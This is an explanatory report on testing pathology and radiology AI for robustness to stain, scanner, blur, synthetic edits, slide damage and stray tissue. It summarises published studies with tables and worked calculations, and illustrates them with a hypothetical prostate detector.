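Chai and colleagues' restained sections allow a direct comparison of stain and scanner effects. The researchers measured the colours in each image and found that the images grouped mostly by scanner and much less by laboratory. One scanner also produced far more varied colours than the other two.

A model's output may change with a small colour difference and not with a large one, so this result does not show that scanners affect diagnoses more than stains do. The experiment also covers only some of the differences between laboratories, because one team cut all the sections and the 30 laboratories only stained them.

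The researchers measured diagnostic accuracy on different slides. They trained seven classifiers on slides from one London hospital, then tested them on more slides from that hospital and on 813 slides mostly from other hospitals. All of these slides were scanned on the same make of scanner. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

| Model | Home laboratory | Mostly outside laboratories | Drop in points |
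|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

The first six are foundation models pretrained on pathology images. ResNet50, an older type of network without that pretraining, lost far more accuracy than any of them. Stain is a plausible cause of the drop, but the two groups of slides came from different patients, and the outside hospitals probably fixed and cut their own tissue. This part of the study is an external test, so it cannot separate the effect of stain from that of harder cases. Running the seven classifiers on the restained sections and counting changed diagnoses would separate them, although with only 14 tumours the estimate would be rough.

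Chai and colleagues also ran a paired scanner experiment, but they varied the training images instead of the test images. They scanned the same slides, eight for each diagnosis, on three scanners, trained a separate classifier on each set of scans, and tested every classifier on slides from an Aperio scanner. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 were noticeably less accurate after training on another make of scanner, while the accuracy of TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed about the same. Virchow was sensitive to the scanner even though it had the smallest drop on outside slides, so a company cannot infer robustness to one kind of change from robustness to another. UNI-v2's embeddings still grouped by scanner within each diagnosis, so a scanner effect visible in a model's embeddings does not always make its diagnoses less accurate.

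### Why some effects are large and others small

The difference in tasks explains part of the disagreement. Pathologists can outline a colorectal tumour by eye, but they cannot reliably see an EGFR mutation on an H&E slide. Software that predicts the mutation relies on faint patterns, and a change in sharpness or contrast may be as large as those patterns. Skrede and colleagues also reduced every image to 1 micrometre per pixel before analysis, which gives images from all scanners the same pixel size and discards much of the fine detail in which they differ. This may have made the software more stable, although the researchers did not test this separately.

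Training differed just as much. Skrede and colleagues trained on 20,270 images from 4,305 patients with four types of cancer. They scanned the slides on two makes of scanner and distorted the training images to add variety. The sarcoma classifiers were trained on 835 slides, all stained in one laboratory and digitised on one make of scanner. The EGFR predictors were trained on 1,144 public images, and their foundation models were frozen, so training for the new task could not change them. Any scanner effect in the embeddings therefore reached the predictor, which had to learn not to rely on it.

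Small changes are harder to detect in some outputs than in others. Even a slight change in the image can shift a logit, but a diagnosis changes only when another diagnosis scores higher, and an outline can shift by a few cells without anyone noticing.

Part of the contrast comes from the metrics. CoV reflects every change in the score, including changes that don't affect a decision. The Dice score can hide a clinically important miss. Suppose a slide has one tumour of 100 square millimetres and a separate deposit of 1 square millimetre. If the software outlines the large tumour perfectly on both scanners but misses the deposit on one, the Dice score falls only from 100% to 99.5%. If the deposit is the only tumour on the slide, missing it lowers the score from 100% to 0%.

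This software performed poorly on small tumours even without a change of scanner. In samples of early bladder cancer, which consist of small fragments, it marked no tumour on 33% of the scans. Skrede and colleagues warn against relying on it where finding small early cancers is very important, and say they cannot predict how it will behave on biopsies. The prostate company can therefore conclude very little from the reassuring result for five scanners, since its detector has to find cancers less than a millimetre long.

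The three studies differ in task, training, output and metric, so their results do not show how much each factor contributes. Running a mutation predictor and a tumour detector on the same rescanned slides, and counting changed decisions for both, would give a much better answer.

### Training on paired slides

Paired slides can also help to correct the problem they reveal. Carloni and colleagues inserted a small network between the frozen foundation model and the step that pools the tiles. They trained it with an extra penalty, ScanGen, on 54 specimens scanned on several machines:

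Penalty = (1 − α) × d(same specimen, different scanners)² + α × max(0, r − d(different specimens, same scanner))²

Here d is the distance between two embeddings. The first term is large when images of the same specimen from two scanners have distant embeddings, so training pulls those embeddings together. The second term is large when the embeddings of two specimens from one scanner are closer than r, so training pushes them apart. Without the second term, the network could minimize the penalty by giving every image the same embedding, which would make results agree perfectly across scanners but leave the predictions useless. α sets the balance between the two terms.

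| Foundation model | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with | CoV without | CoV with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

CoV fell for every model, by between 8% and 69%. AUC also rose for every model, by 0.011 to 0.034, but the paper gives no confidence intervals, and with 224 specimens these small gains could be partly due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that ScanGen did not harm accuracy than that it improved it. Agreement between the two magnifications worsened for GigaPath, so ScanGen did not help with every kind of variation.

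Extra training with only three scanners reduced CoV across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The worst combinations most often included two Leica models, probably because similar scanners give the network little variation to learn from. All of these results come from a test on the same six scanners, some or all of which were also used in the training, so they do not establish how well the method works on a new scanner.

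A simpler approach is to add varied slides to ordinary training. Chai and colleagues added 121 slides from their multi-hospital collection to the 835 from the home hospital. Accuracy on the multi-hospital test slides rose significantly for UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and ResNet50. The changes for Virchow, TITAN and PRISM could have been due to chance. Three models became slightly less accurate on the home hospital's slides. The extra slides came from the same collection as the test slides, so some laboratories may have contributed to both. The improvement could be smaller at a hospital that contributed to neither.

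Newer methods adjust the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* does this using matched tiles from several scanners and stains, without diagnostic labels. If the prostate company trained on paired slides, it would need to exclude at least one scanner and one staining laboratory from all training, including any such adjustment, and use them for the final paired test.

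## Testing with altered and synthetic images

In a perturbation test, a program alters a stored image in a controlled way, and the tester records how the AI's output changes. Restaining and rescanning slides takes weeks of laboratory work and covers only the stains and scanners available to the tester. A program can make a hundred versions of one slide image, from barely blurred to unreadable, with little work. But it only imitates the effects of real staining and scanning, and experts disagree about how much a developer can conclude from the results.

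### How a perturbation test works

Suppose the company with the hypothetical prostate detector wants to test it on blurred slides. It starts with a fault that occurs in real laboratories, where a tissue section can vary in thickness, so a scanner that focuses at one height leaves other areas out of focus.

Next the company needs a formula that imitates the fault. A common choice for blur is a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d gets a weight proportional to:

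w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

A larger σ spreads the average over a wider area and blurs the image more. The company should set σ in micrometres of tissue, not pixels, because pixel size differs between scanners.

The company then chooses several levels of blur severity. The lowest should be zero, where the image goes through every step of the program except the blur. This reveals errors caused by the other steps, such as saving the file again. To set the upper levels, the company can measure the sharpness of out-of-focus scans in its archive.

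Pathologists then examine a sample of the altered images, mixed with untouched ones and real blurred scans. They judge whether each image could have come from a laboratory and whether they can still make the diagnosis. If an image looks unrealistic, the software's failure on it may not matter. If no pathologist could make the diagnosis from an image, the software should reject it, and a correct answer would be luck.

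Finally, the company runs the same software version at the same threshold on every image and plots performance against severity. The table gives invented results for 200 cancer slides.

| Blur (σ, in micrometres) | Slides pathologists can still diagnose | Cancers detected among these | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 190 | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 188 | 94.0% |
| 1 | 198 | 176 | 88.9% |
| 2 | 170 | 119 | 70.0% |
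| 4 | 40 | 12 | 30.0% |

At 1 micrometre, pathologists can still diagnose 99% of the slides, but the software's sensitivity has fallen by six percentage points. The company should worry most about this result, because a technician would probably let such a scan through. The 30% at the bottom matters less, although it looks worse, because four in five of those slides need a new scan anyway.

Some alterations reproduce the real fault much more faithfully than others.

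| Change | How testers imitate it | What the imitation can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Save the image again at lower quality | The scanner has usually compressed the original once already |
| Rotation or flipping | Move the pixels | Very little on a slide, but flipping a chest radiograph puts the heart on the wrong side |
| Brightness and contrast | Shift or stretch the pixel values | Detail that a badly exposed image would have lost is still there |
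| Blur | Average neighbouring pixels | Real blur varies across the tissue |
| Noise | Add random values to the pixels | Noise in CT forms patterns and depends on the size of the patient |
| Dust or a thread | Paste in a picture of a real one | A real thread can also spoil the focus around it |

### Twelve alterations of prostate slides

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, applied 12 alterations to tiles from prostate slides to test software that had been more than 98% accurate on outside data. Each of the six test sets had 50,000 tumour tiles, 50,000 tiles of benign glands and 20,000 tiles of other benign tissue. Every alteration made the software less accurate.

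| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Blur with a filter 3 pixels wide | 4.95% of tumour tiles missed |
| JPEG quality lowered from 80 to 15 | F1 score still above 0.95, with a sudden fall below 15 |
| Flipping | F1 above 0.98 |
| Random rotation | F1 above 0.976 |
| Stretching the tissue | F1 between 0.959 and 0.980 |
| A synthetic thread across the tile | F1 as low as 0.92 |

The blur result is the most worrying because pathologists considered that level of blur tolerable. Even at the mildest level, the software missed 372 of 50,000 tumour tiles. However, the filter at that level was one pixel wide, so it averaged each pixel only with itself and should have changed nothing. Those misses may therefore come from another processing step, which a run at zero severity would have revealed.

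The researchers used only tiles that the software had classified correctly before the alteration, so the F1 score started at a perfect 1.0 and could only fall. In ordinary use, an alteration also corrects some errors by chance. In the prostate company's pale-stain test, for example, this design would have included the four newly missed cancers but excluded the two newly detected ones.

Missing 5% of tumour tiles does not mean missing 5% of cancers, because a large tumour fills hundreds of tiles and the software needs to recognise only some of them. A small cancer fills few tiles, so missing those tiles can mean missing the cancer. A specialist pathologist sorted the tumour tiles that the software missed under stronger blur and found two recognisable groups: tiles with very little tumour, and tiles with tumour that closely resembles benign glands. In a needle biopsy with half a millimetre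 of cancer, all the tumour tiles may be of these kinds.

Two further results affect how a company should choose its starting images. The software handled every alteration better on tiles from its own training set than on other tiles, so a stress test on training images will overstate its robustness. Increases in brightness and contrast did the most harm in one dataset, whose scanner an operator had adjusted by eye. A 10% increase is relative to the image's original brightness, so the same setting can be mild for one laboratory's images and severe for another's.

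Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues left out tissue folds because folds are hard to simulate. The quality-control paper *GrandQC* reports that nearly all scanned slides contain several artefacts. Developers therefore still need real damaged slides for the faults that software cannot imitate.

### Changing the stain mathematically

To imitate a weaker stain well, a program first has to calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains. Simply brightening the image would also brighten the empty glass and would treat both dyes alike.

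Each layer of dye lets through a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it. Two layers that each pass half the light together pass a quarter. A logarithm turns this multiplication into addition and gives the optical density:

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

Here, I is the pixel's brightness in one colour channel, and I₀ is the brightness of clear glass, usually 255. A pixel with a brightness of 25.5 has an optical density of 1. Doubling the amount of dye doubles the optical density.

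Every pixel has three optical densities, for red, green and blue. Each dye absorbs the three colours in its own proportions, which form its stain vector, s. The program describes the pixel as a mixture:

OD ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R

The amounts i_H and i_E are the intensities of haematoxylin and eosin. The third term is a residual for colour that neither dye accounts for. To find a slide's stain vectors, the program plots the optical densities of many tissue pixels as points in three dimensions. In a slide with two dyes, most points lie close to a plane. The program finds this plane by singular value decomposition, which identifies the main directions in a cloud of points. It then locates the two stain vectors within the plane.

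Suppose the haematoxylin vector is (0.56, 0.72, 0.41) and the eosin vector is (0.22, 0.80, 0.56). A purple pixel with red, green and blue values of 101, 54 and 98 has optical densities of about 0.40, 0.67 and 0.42. These densities correspond to about 0.6 units of haematoxylin and 0.3 units of eosin. To simulate a stain of half the strength, the program halves both amounts and converts the result back to brightness. The pixel becomes a paler purple, with values of about 160, 117 and 158, while clear glass stays at 255.

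Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, used this method to move a slide to a chosen stain. Their program scales each dye from the intensity measured on the slide, M, to a target intensity, T, and can replace the slide's stain vectors with target vectors s′:

OD′ = i_H (T_H / M_H) s′_H + i_E (T_E / M_E) s′_E + 0.01 i_R s_R

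I′ = I₀ × 10^(−OD′)

M is the 95th percentile of each dye's intensity, which represents well-stained tissue without giving weight to extremes such as blood. Changing only T makes the stain paler or darker, while changing only the vectors alters the hue. The angle between the two vectors measures how much the dyes differ in colour, so the blue-purple nuclei and the pink background look more alike when the angle is small.

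### 306 classifiers under four simulated stains

A tester could choose a value for T that no laboratory would produce, so Schoenpflug and colleagues took their targets from real slides. They measured the stain vectors and intensities in PLISM, the dataset of restained and rescanned tissue, and published them as a reference library. They excluded two of its 13 stains because leaving the tissue in haematoxylin overnight had made it unrealistically dark. From the rest, they chose the palest and darkest combinations of stain and scanner, and two standard haematoxylin recipes, one that gave very distinct colours and another that gave very similar ones.

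In PLISM, the amount of haematoxylin varied more between stains than between scanners, but the angle between the two dyes' colours varied about twice as much between scanners. A laboratory can therefore correct a pale slide by changing its staining protocol, but this may work less well when the scanner has made the two dyes' colours more similar.

Researchers tested classifiers that predict microsatellite instability (MSI) in colorectal cancer from an H&E slide. MSI is a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA, which affects the choice of treatment. The reference standard was a laboratory test on the tumour. The researchers trained 300 classifiers on public slides from TCGA, 100 built on each of three foundation models, and varied the training details as different developers might. They added six published classifiers and tested all 306 on slides from 738 patients in a separate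 collection, SurGen.

Each classifier had one AUC on the original slides and one under each simulated stain. Schoenpflug and colleagues defined robustness as the highest of these five AUCs minus the lowest, so a smaller number means a more robust classifier. In the table, one point is 0.01 of AUC.

| Stain | Target | Classifiers that did best on it | Median change in AUC | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
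| Original slides | None | 65 | – | – |
| Pale | Haematoxylin 0.68, eosin 0.63 | 30 | −0.50 points | 4.50 points |
| Dark | Haematoxylin 3.22, eosin 2.02 | 127 | +0.12 points | 4.36 points |
| Distinct colours | 15.9° between the dyes | 51 | −0.07 points | 3.17 points |
| Similar colours | 5.0° between the dyes | 33 | −0.57 points | 7.78 points |

The typical classifier's performance barely changed, but a few classifiers performed much worse. The gap between a classifier's best and worst AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. On the original slides, AUCs ranged from 0.769 to 0.911.

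More accurate classifiers tended to be slightly steadier. The correlation between AUC and the range was −0.28 in the paper's results section and −0.22 in its abstract. On either figure, accuracy accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness, so a company cannot assume that the most accurate classifier will also be the most robust to a new stain. The correlation was moderate for classifiers built on the foundation model UNI2-h (−0.51), weaker for those built on Virchow2 (−0.36) and not statistically significant for those built on H-Optimus-1.

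Ten classifiers had an AUC above 0.90 and a range below 0.03. One of the published classifiers and the best of those built on UNI2-h both reached an AUC of 0.911, but the published one had a range of 0.021, while all the UNI2-h classifiers in this group had ranges of 0.013 or less. Schoenpflug and colleagues argue that robustness can distinguish models with similar accuracy. This is a good reason to measure it, but the ranking here is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the range were wider than the difference in range between the UNI2-h classifiers and the others. The intervals were typically 0.019 wide for the UNI2-h classifiers and about 0.03 wide for the others.

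The dark stain gave the best results surprisingly often, perhaps partly because of how it was simulated. Every simulated slide has the same target intensity, whereas the originals vary widely, so the simulated set is more uniform than any a hospital would produce. The program also multiplies the dye already recorded in each pixel, which cannot hide the detail that a truly overstained nucleus would lose. This result therefore does not justify making a laboratory's stain darker.

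AUC would not reveal a pale stain that lowered every score equally, even though this could change the results of a product with a fixed threshold. Schoenpflug and colleagues leave the stability of the scores to future work. Some SurGen slides also had more distinct colours than any in the simulation, with angles up to 23.6°. The researchers recommend that laboratories measure their own stains over time and simulate the edges of the range they find.

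A strong argument for the method is that it avoids a large amount of laboratory work. Training and testing took 444 hours of graphics-processor time in total, while physically restaining tissue from 738 patients in four ways would have meant cutting, staining and scanning nearly 3,000 new sections.

### Stress tests on radiographs

Doctors estimate a child's bone age from a hand radiograph and compare it with the child's real age to detect growth disorders. In 2017 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a competition for software that estimates bone age. The winning model, by the company 16 Bit, agreed almost perfectly with radiologists (concordance 0.991), according to AuntMinnie's *bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world*. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues later stress-tested the model, and RSNA (2024) cites their test in its description of the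 model.

*Stress-Testing Deep Learning Models* describes tests of a model on 1,425 images from a competition and 1,202 from an outside collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. The alterations included rotation, flipping, inverted pixels, changes in brightness, contrast and resolution, and an added left or right marker like those radiographers use. The model did well on unaltered images from both collections, but 15 of the 21 alterations significantly increased its average error. Flipping, contrast changes and a left marker made no significant difference on the competition's images but increased the error on the outside ones, so a developer who had stress-tested only on the competition's images would have missed those three weaknesses.

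The researchers also counted clinically significant errors, which AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* defines as errors that would change the diagnosis. They counted these only in the DHA images, because the competition's data did not include the children's real ages. According to Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests*, the model made such errors in 57% of its readings of altered DHA images.

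The 57% figure depends on which alterations the researchers included and how strong they made them, and they checked only some of the altered images. A hospital would not see errors on 57% of its patients, because it doesn't turn most of its radiographs upside down or invert their pixels, and a radiographer would correct some of the faults before the image reached any software. The result is still serious because the model had no reliable safeguard against giving a confident-looking age for an image it could not read properly.

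Developers can also make a stress test too easy by reusing the image alterations from training. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a newer bone-age model with an average error of 5.6 months and calls its performance robust "under computational stressors". The model's developers had altered the training images to add variety, which is good practice, but they used the same alterations in the stress test. The result shows that the model learned to handle those alterations. To find out whether it can handle others, the developers would need to keep some types of alteration out of training, just as they keep out images from some hospitals.

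### Images edited or created by generative AI

Generative models can make changes that simple formulas cannot, such as removing a marker from a radiograph and filling in the background, but it is hard to know what else they have changed. Researchers made 600 edited versions of 200 radiographs from the RSNA competition by asking the image generator gpt-image-1 to remove objects that were not part of the hand. Removing these objects should not affect a child's bone age, but the average error of the bone-age software rose from 6.3 to 30.1 months. The AUC of software that predicts a child's sex from the same image fell from 0.955 to 0.704.

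The brightness of the edited images also shifted, so the generator may have redrawn the bones as well as changing the labels. This result would be a dramatic failure of the diagnostic software only if the labels were all that changed. A tester can guard against unintended changes by allowing edits only inside a marked area and copying every other pixel from the original. Radiologists should also compare the anatomy before and after editing, since an edited hand can look natural and still have the bones of an older child.

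Some generators create whole images of patients who do not exist. These images are appealing for rare diseases, because a company might otherwise need tens of thousands of consecutive cases to find enough real examples. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, the radiology guide, mentions synthetic cases as one way to represent such diseases, but says that researchers are still investigating the biases these cases could introduce.

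Synthetic images may be worst for rare tumours, where developers need them most. In *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images*, two pathologists rated synthetic images of pancreatic tumours, and the more common types tended to score higher. The training data probably included more examples of these types, although the rarer tumours may also be harder to generate. All the original slides came from one institution, and one of the two raters had helped to develop the system.

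### Commercial test suites

Companies also sell perturbation tests as software. Lakera (2023) announced radiology tests for its product MLTest. The tests simulate double exposure, grid lines, static electricity, dead pixels, poor focus, changes in lighting and different patient positions. Lakera says such tests are "a great predictor of model performance in the wild", but its announcement gives no data to support this.

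In a case study, Lakera used MLTest to test an open-source model that detects COVID-19 in chest radiographs on altered images. Trained radiologists confirmed that the altered images could occur in practice. The company says severe problems appeared for almost half of the original test images, including some where a barely visible change reversed the model's result.

"Almost half" is hard to interpret without knowing how many altered versions of each image Lakera tried. If each small change has an independent 3% chance of reversing the model's answer, and the tester tries 20 changes on each image, the chance that at least one reverses the answer is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. The same model would then look fairly stable if the report counted altered versions (3%) but very fragile if it counted original images (46%).

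Lakera's website now promotes Lakera Guard, a security product for large language models, and it is unclear whether the company still sells MLTest.

### Whether altered images can replace real ones

Homeyer and colleagues accept altered and synthetic images for training but not for test sets. They argue that every simulation uses a simplified model of how real images vary, so it is likely to bias the test set and make "meaningful performance measurement impossible". The checklist in their preprint includes the instruction "Avoid synthetic data". Four of the preprint's authors worked at Lakera, which sold tests that used altered images. Lakera promoted its MLTest product on the same page where it announced the paper.

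A developer can follow the advice of both Homeyer and colleagues and Lakera by using altered images to look for failures and real ones to estimate how often failures occur. Homeyer and colleagues are concerned with the test set that measures how well a finished product performs, while Lakera recommended MLTest mainly for finding weaknesses before clinical validation.

The earlier blur table shows why the two purposes need different evidence. Averaging its five sensitivities gives 75.6%, but that number describes no hospital, because it treats the severest blur as being as common as no blur. Suppose a hospital finds that 90% of its slides are sharp, 7% have blur of about 0.5 micrometres, 2% have 1 micrometre and 1% have 2 micrometres. Its expected sensitivity is:

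0.90 × 95.0 + 0.07 × 94.0 + 0.02 × 88.9 + 0.01 × 70.0 = 94.6%

At a hospital with a worse scanner, where the shares are 60%, 20%, 12% and 8%, the expected sensitivity is 92.1%. Hospitals can measure these shares on routine slides without knowing any diagnoses, which takes much less work than building a test set. But the calculation assumes that software does equally well on simulated and real blur, and that blur is no more common on difficult slides than on easy ones.

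A study of radiology reports suggests that synthetic errors can mislead testers even when they closely imitate real ones. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* tested whether language models could find reports that confuse left and right. The researchers made each synthetic error by swapping a single "left" or "right" in a report, because 117 of 120 real faulty reports contained exactly one error. The models still found a smaller share of the real errors than of the synthetic ones. The synthetic errors matched the number of mistakes in real reports but not the circumstances in which people make them. Because the experiment used text, it does not show how large the gap would be for images. However, a blur filter has the same weakness if real blur occurs mostly on thick or folded tissue.

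The prostate company can check its simulation because its test plan already includes 200 slides scanned both in focus and partly out of focus. It can digitally blur the sharp scans to match the out-of-focus ones and compare the results. If real blur changes the decision on 12 slides, and simulated blur changes it on four of those and one other, the simulation fails to reproduce eight real changes and the company should not use it to estimate sensitivity. None of the stress tests described above made this comparison, so they are much better evidence that a weakness exists than of how many patients it would affect.

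Separating the two purposes therefore settles most of the dispute, but it doesn't establish Lakera's claim that its tests predict performance in practice. To support that claim, a company would have to stress-test many models, run the same models at new hospitals, and show that the ones that did best in simulation also did best on real patients. The distinction also doesn't help when a disease is so rare that nobody can collect enough real cases. A developer then has to choose between a synthetic estimate with unknown bias and a real one with a very wide confidence interval. The real estimate is safer because the reader can at least see from the interval how uncertain it is.

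The FDA's draft guidance is more permissive about synthetic data than Homeyer and colleagues are, since it allows such data if the manufacturer justifies them. The draft defines synthetic data as artificially created and generally containing no real information about individuals, so a blurred copy of a real patient's slide does not clearly qualify. Deliberate blurring may also conflict with the draft's limits on processing test images. A manufacturer that wants to submit a perturbation test would be wise to ask the agency beforehand how it will classify the images, and to report the results separately from the main test on unaltered slides.

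## Damaged slides, contaminated slides and rejected images

Simulation works poorly for folds and tears, so a tester also needs slides with real damage. These may be rarer in archives than in daily work, because a laboratory that remakes a damaged slide may keep only the new one. The prostate company should therefore ask each laboratory to scan its damaged slides before replacing them.

| Defect | How it arises | What a pathologist does | How a tile-based model can go wrong |
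|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | The section doubles over during cutting or mounting | Ignores the folded strip or orders a new section | Two layers of nuclei look dark and crowded, as in cancer |
| Tear | The blade or rough handling splits the section | Reads across the gap | The gap breaks up a gland or looks like the space inside one |
| Air bubble | Air stays under the cover slip | Has the slide remounted | The bubble distorts the tissue, and its rim can look like tissue |
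| Pen mark | Someone writes on the glass | Wipes the glass | Ink hides cells, or the software treats ink as tissue |
| Poor focus | The tissue is uneven or the scanner misjudges its height | Refocuses the microscope or asks for a new scan | Nuclei lose the detail that separates cancer from benign tissue |
| Stray tissue | A fragment of another specimen lands on the slide | Recognises it and disregards it | The model treats the fragment as the patient's own tissue |

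A fold doubles the optical density of the tissue, so ordinary nuclei can look as dark as cancerous ones. *GrandQC* reports that artefacts caused two cancer detectors to find tumours falsely in 7 of 33 colorectal regions and 18 of 105 lung regions, all selected from benign tissue. These results do not measure how often such errors occur on routine slides, but they confirm that software can mistake real defects for cancer.

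Some defects are reversible, so a technician can run a paired test by scanning a slide with a bubble or pen marks, repairing it and scanning it again. *Tissue Artifact Segmentation and Severity Analysis for Automated Diagnosis* (2024) reports that rescanning can correct poor focus but not tissue damage, so the closest comparison for a fold is a new section from the same block.

Software can also fail at the step that separates tissue from empty glass, before the diagnostic model receives any tiles. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* compared a neural network with a simple brightness threshold for this step in prostate software. The neural network was less likely to miss all the tissue on a slide. Missing large pieces of tissue was the error most likely to make the software miss a cancer.

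As with tumour outlines, tissue detection can get a high Dice score and still miss a small fragment, even one that contains the only cancer on the slide. *SCOUT* (Tommasino and Rinaldi, 2026) addresses this with a system that estimates where its tissue outline is likely to be wrong and sends doubtful slides for review.

### Tissue from another patient or organ

Stray tissue can reach a slide at several stages. A poorly cleaned instrument can carry it from one specimen to the next, and fragments can drift between specimens that share a processing fluid. Technicians float sections in a water bath, and a fragment left floating there can stick to a later slide, which is why pathologists call it a floater. Biopsy needles can also pick up tissue from organs they pass through.

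Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, cite studies that found contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with an average size of 1 square millimetre. About 13% of the contaminants looked like tumour, and 0.4% carried a high risk of misdiagnosis. At these rates, a laboratory that makes a million slides a year could expect up to 30,000 contaminated slides, including up to 120 with a high risk of misdiagnosis.

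Pathologists learn early in training to recognise contaminating tissue. However, according to Lamothe, Peric and colleagues (2023), there are no published criteria for defining a contaminant and no standard procedure for investigating one, so practice varies. A test set therefore needs its own rule for labelling contaminated slides. For example, if a benign prostate biopsy carries a fragment of another patient's cancer, the correct diagnosis for the biopsied patient is still benign.

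### Four models and nine contaminants

Irmakci and colleagues trained three models on placenta slides and one on prostate biopsies. They took one slide of each of nine contaminants: bladder, blood, colon, fallopian tube, placenta, prostate, skin, small bowel and umbilical cord. They randomly selected tiles from these slides and digitally added them to each patient's tiles, without removing or changing any of the patient's own. A dose of 10% means ten contaminant tiles for every 100 from the patient.

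| Task | Result without contaminant | Contaminant | Result with contaminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a disease of the blood vessels in the placental membranes | Balanced accuracy 0.74 | Prostate, 1% | 0.69 |
| Estimate the length of the pregnancy | Average error 1.66 weeks | Bladder, 10% | 3.36 weeks |
| Classify visible placental lesions | 4 slides wrongly classified as blood clots | Blood, 20% | 26.5 slides on average |
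| Detect prostate cancer | 20 false alarms on 314 benign samples | Bladder, 10% | 51 false alarms on average |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing scores 0.5. At a dose of 10%, prostate tissue reduced the first model almost to that level. Small bowel, fallopian tube and bladder caused false alarms, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate caused missed disease. A company that tested only one contaminant could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which error to expect.

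The paper's abstract and results section differ in places. The abstract gives the pregnancy model's error as 2.37 weeks with 10% bladder, but the results section gives that figure for 5%. The abstract also says blood made the lesion model miss clots, but the results show it finding clots that were not there. The table follows the results section.

The pregnancy model's estimates stayed correlated with the true ages even when its errors were large. With 30% bladder tissue, the average error reached 6.87 weeks, but R², which measures the strength of that correlation, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. The contaminant had lowered all the estimates by similar amounts, so their order hardly changed.

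The prostate model produced the most extreme result. The researchers added the ten bladder tiles it weighted most heavily to every benign sample, and the model then raised a false alarm on 306 of 316 (97%). The paper gives the tiles' combined area as 0.033 square millimetres. It should be about 0.14 at the stated magnification, but either figure is well below the size of an average contaminant. The researchers deliberately chose these tiles as a worst case, much like an adversarial test, so the random tiles in the table are a better guide to ordinary contamination.

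### Why stray tissue attracts attention

All four models used attention pooling. The network gives each tile a score s, converts the scores into weights a that add up to 1, and averages the tiles' embeddings h with those weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

z = Σ aᵢ hᵢ

The last part of the network makes its decision from z. Because the weights add up to 1, any weight on a stray tile reduces the weight left for the patient's tissue. Jeffery Goldstein, one of the researchers, calls this "zero sum" in Northwestern University's *When lab trained AI meets the real world mistakes can happen* (2024). Suppose a slide has 100 prostate tiles and ten bladder tiles, and each bladder tile gets twice the weight of a prostate tile. The bladder tiles are 9% of the total but receive 17% of the attention (20/120).

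Such weights are realistic. The pregnancy model gave the average prostate tile twice as much attention as the average placenta tile. In one prostate biopsy with 10% bladder tissue, three of the four tiles with the most attention came from the bladder. But the pregnancy model also gave umbilical cord a lot of attention without becoming significantly less accurate, so a tester has to measure changes in the result as well as attention. Misplaced attention is still a problem in itself if the product uses attention to show pathologists where to look.

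### How far the contamination results apply

The bladder slide contained a low-grade tumour, and the colon slide contained a growth that can become cancer. Because the bladder tissue was abnormal, normal bladder lining might cause fewer false alarms in a prostate detector. The experiment used only one slide of each contaminant, so it cannot show whether this is true. The researchers also added the tiles after scanning, so they did not test whether tissue detection would have removed some fragments or how the models handle stray tissue lying on top of the patient's own. The networks that produced the embeddings were trained on everyday photographs, so foundation models trained on pathology slides may respond differently.

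A rough calculation shows how much the type of contaminant matters. At the 3% contamination rate, 300 of 10,000 benign prostate slides would be contaminated. If every contaminant acted like the 10% dose of bladder tumour, the false alarm rate on those 300 slides would rise from about 6% to 16%, adding 30 false alarms. If only the 13% of contaminants that look like tumour had this effect, the increase would be about four false alarms.

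Bladder tissue is a plausible contaminant. *Tissue Contamination during Transportation of Formalin-Fixed, Paraffin-Embedded Blocks* describes an experiment that sent crumbly and spongy tissues through a pneumatic tube in shared containers. Contamination reached 14.9% under these artificial conditions, and the lining of the urinary tract was among the tissues that spread most readily.

Other studies have found similar errors on real slides. Irmakci and colleagues cite one in which a floater on one of 80 slides led to a false finding of metastatic breast cancer. In another study, the only false alarm among 34 pancreatic samples came from stomach tissue that the needle had picked up. The tissue that needles pick up can also differ systematically between hospitals. Surgeons used to take most prostate biopsies through the rectum, which can add fragments of bowel, but they now take many through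 the skin behind the scrotum. The prostate company needs test slides from both routes.

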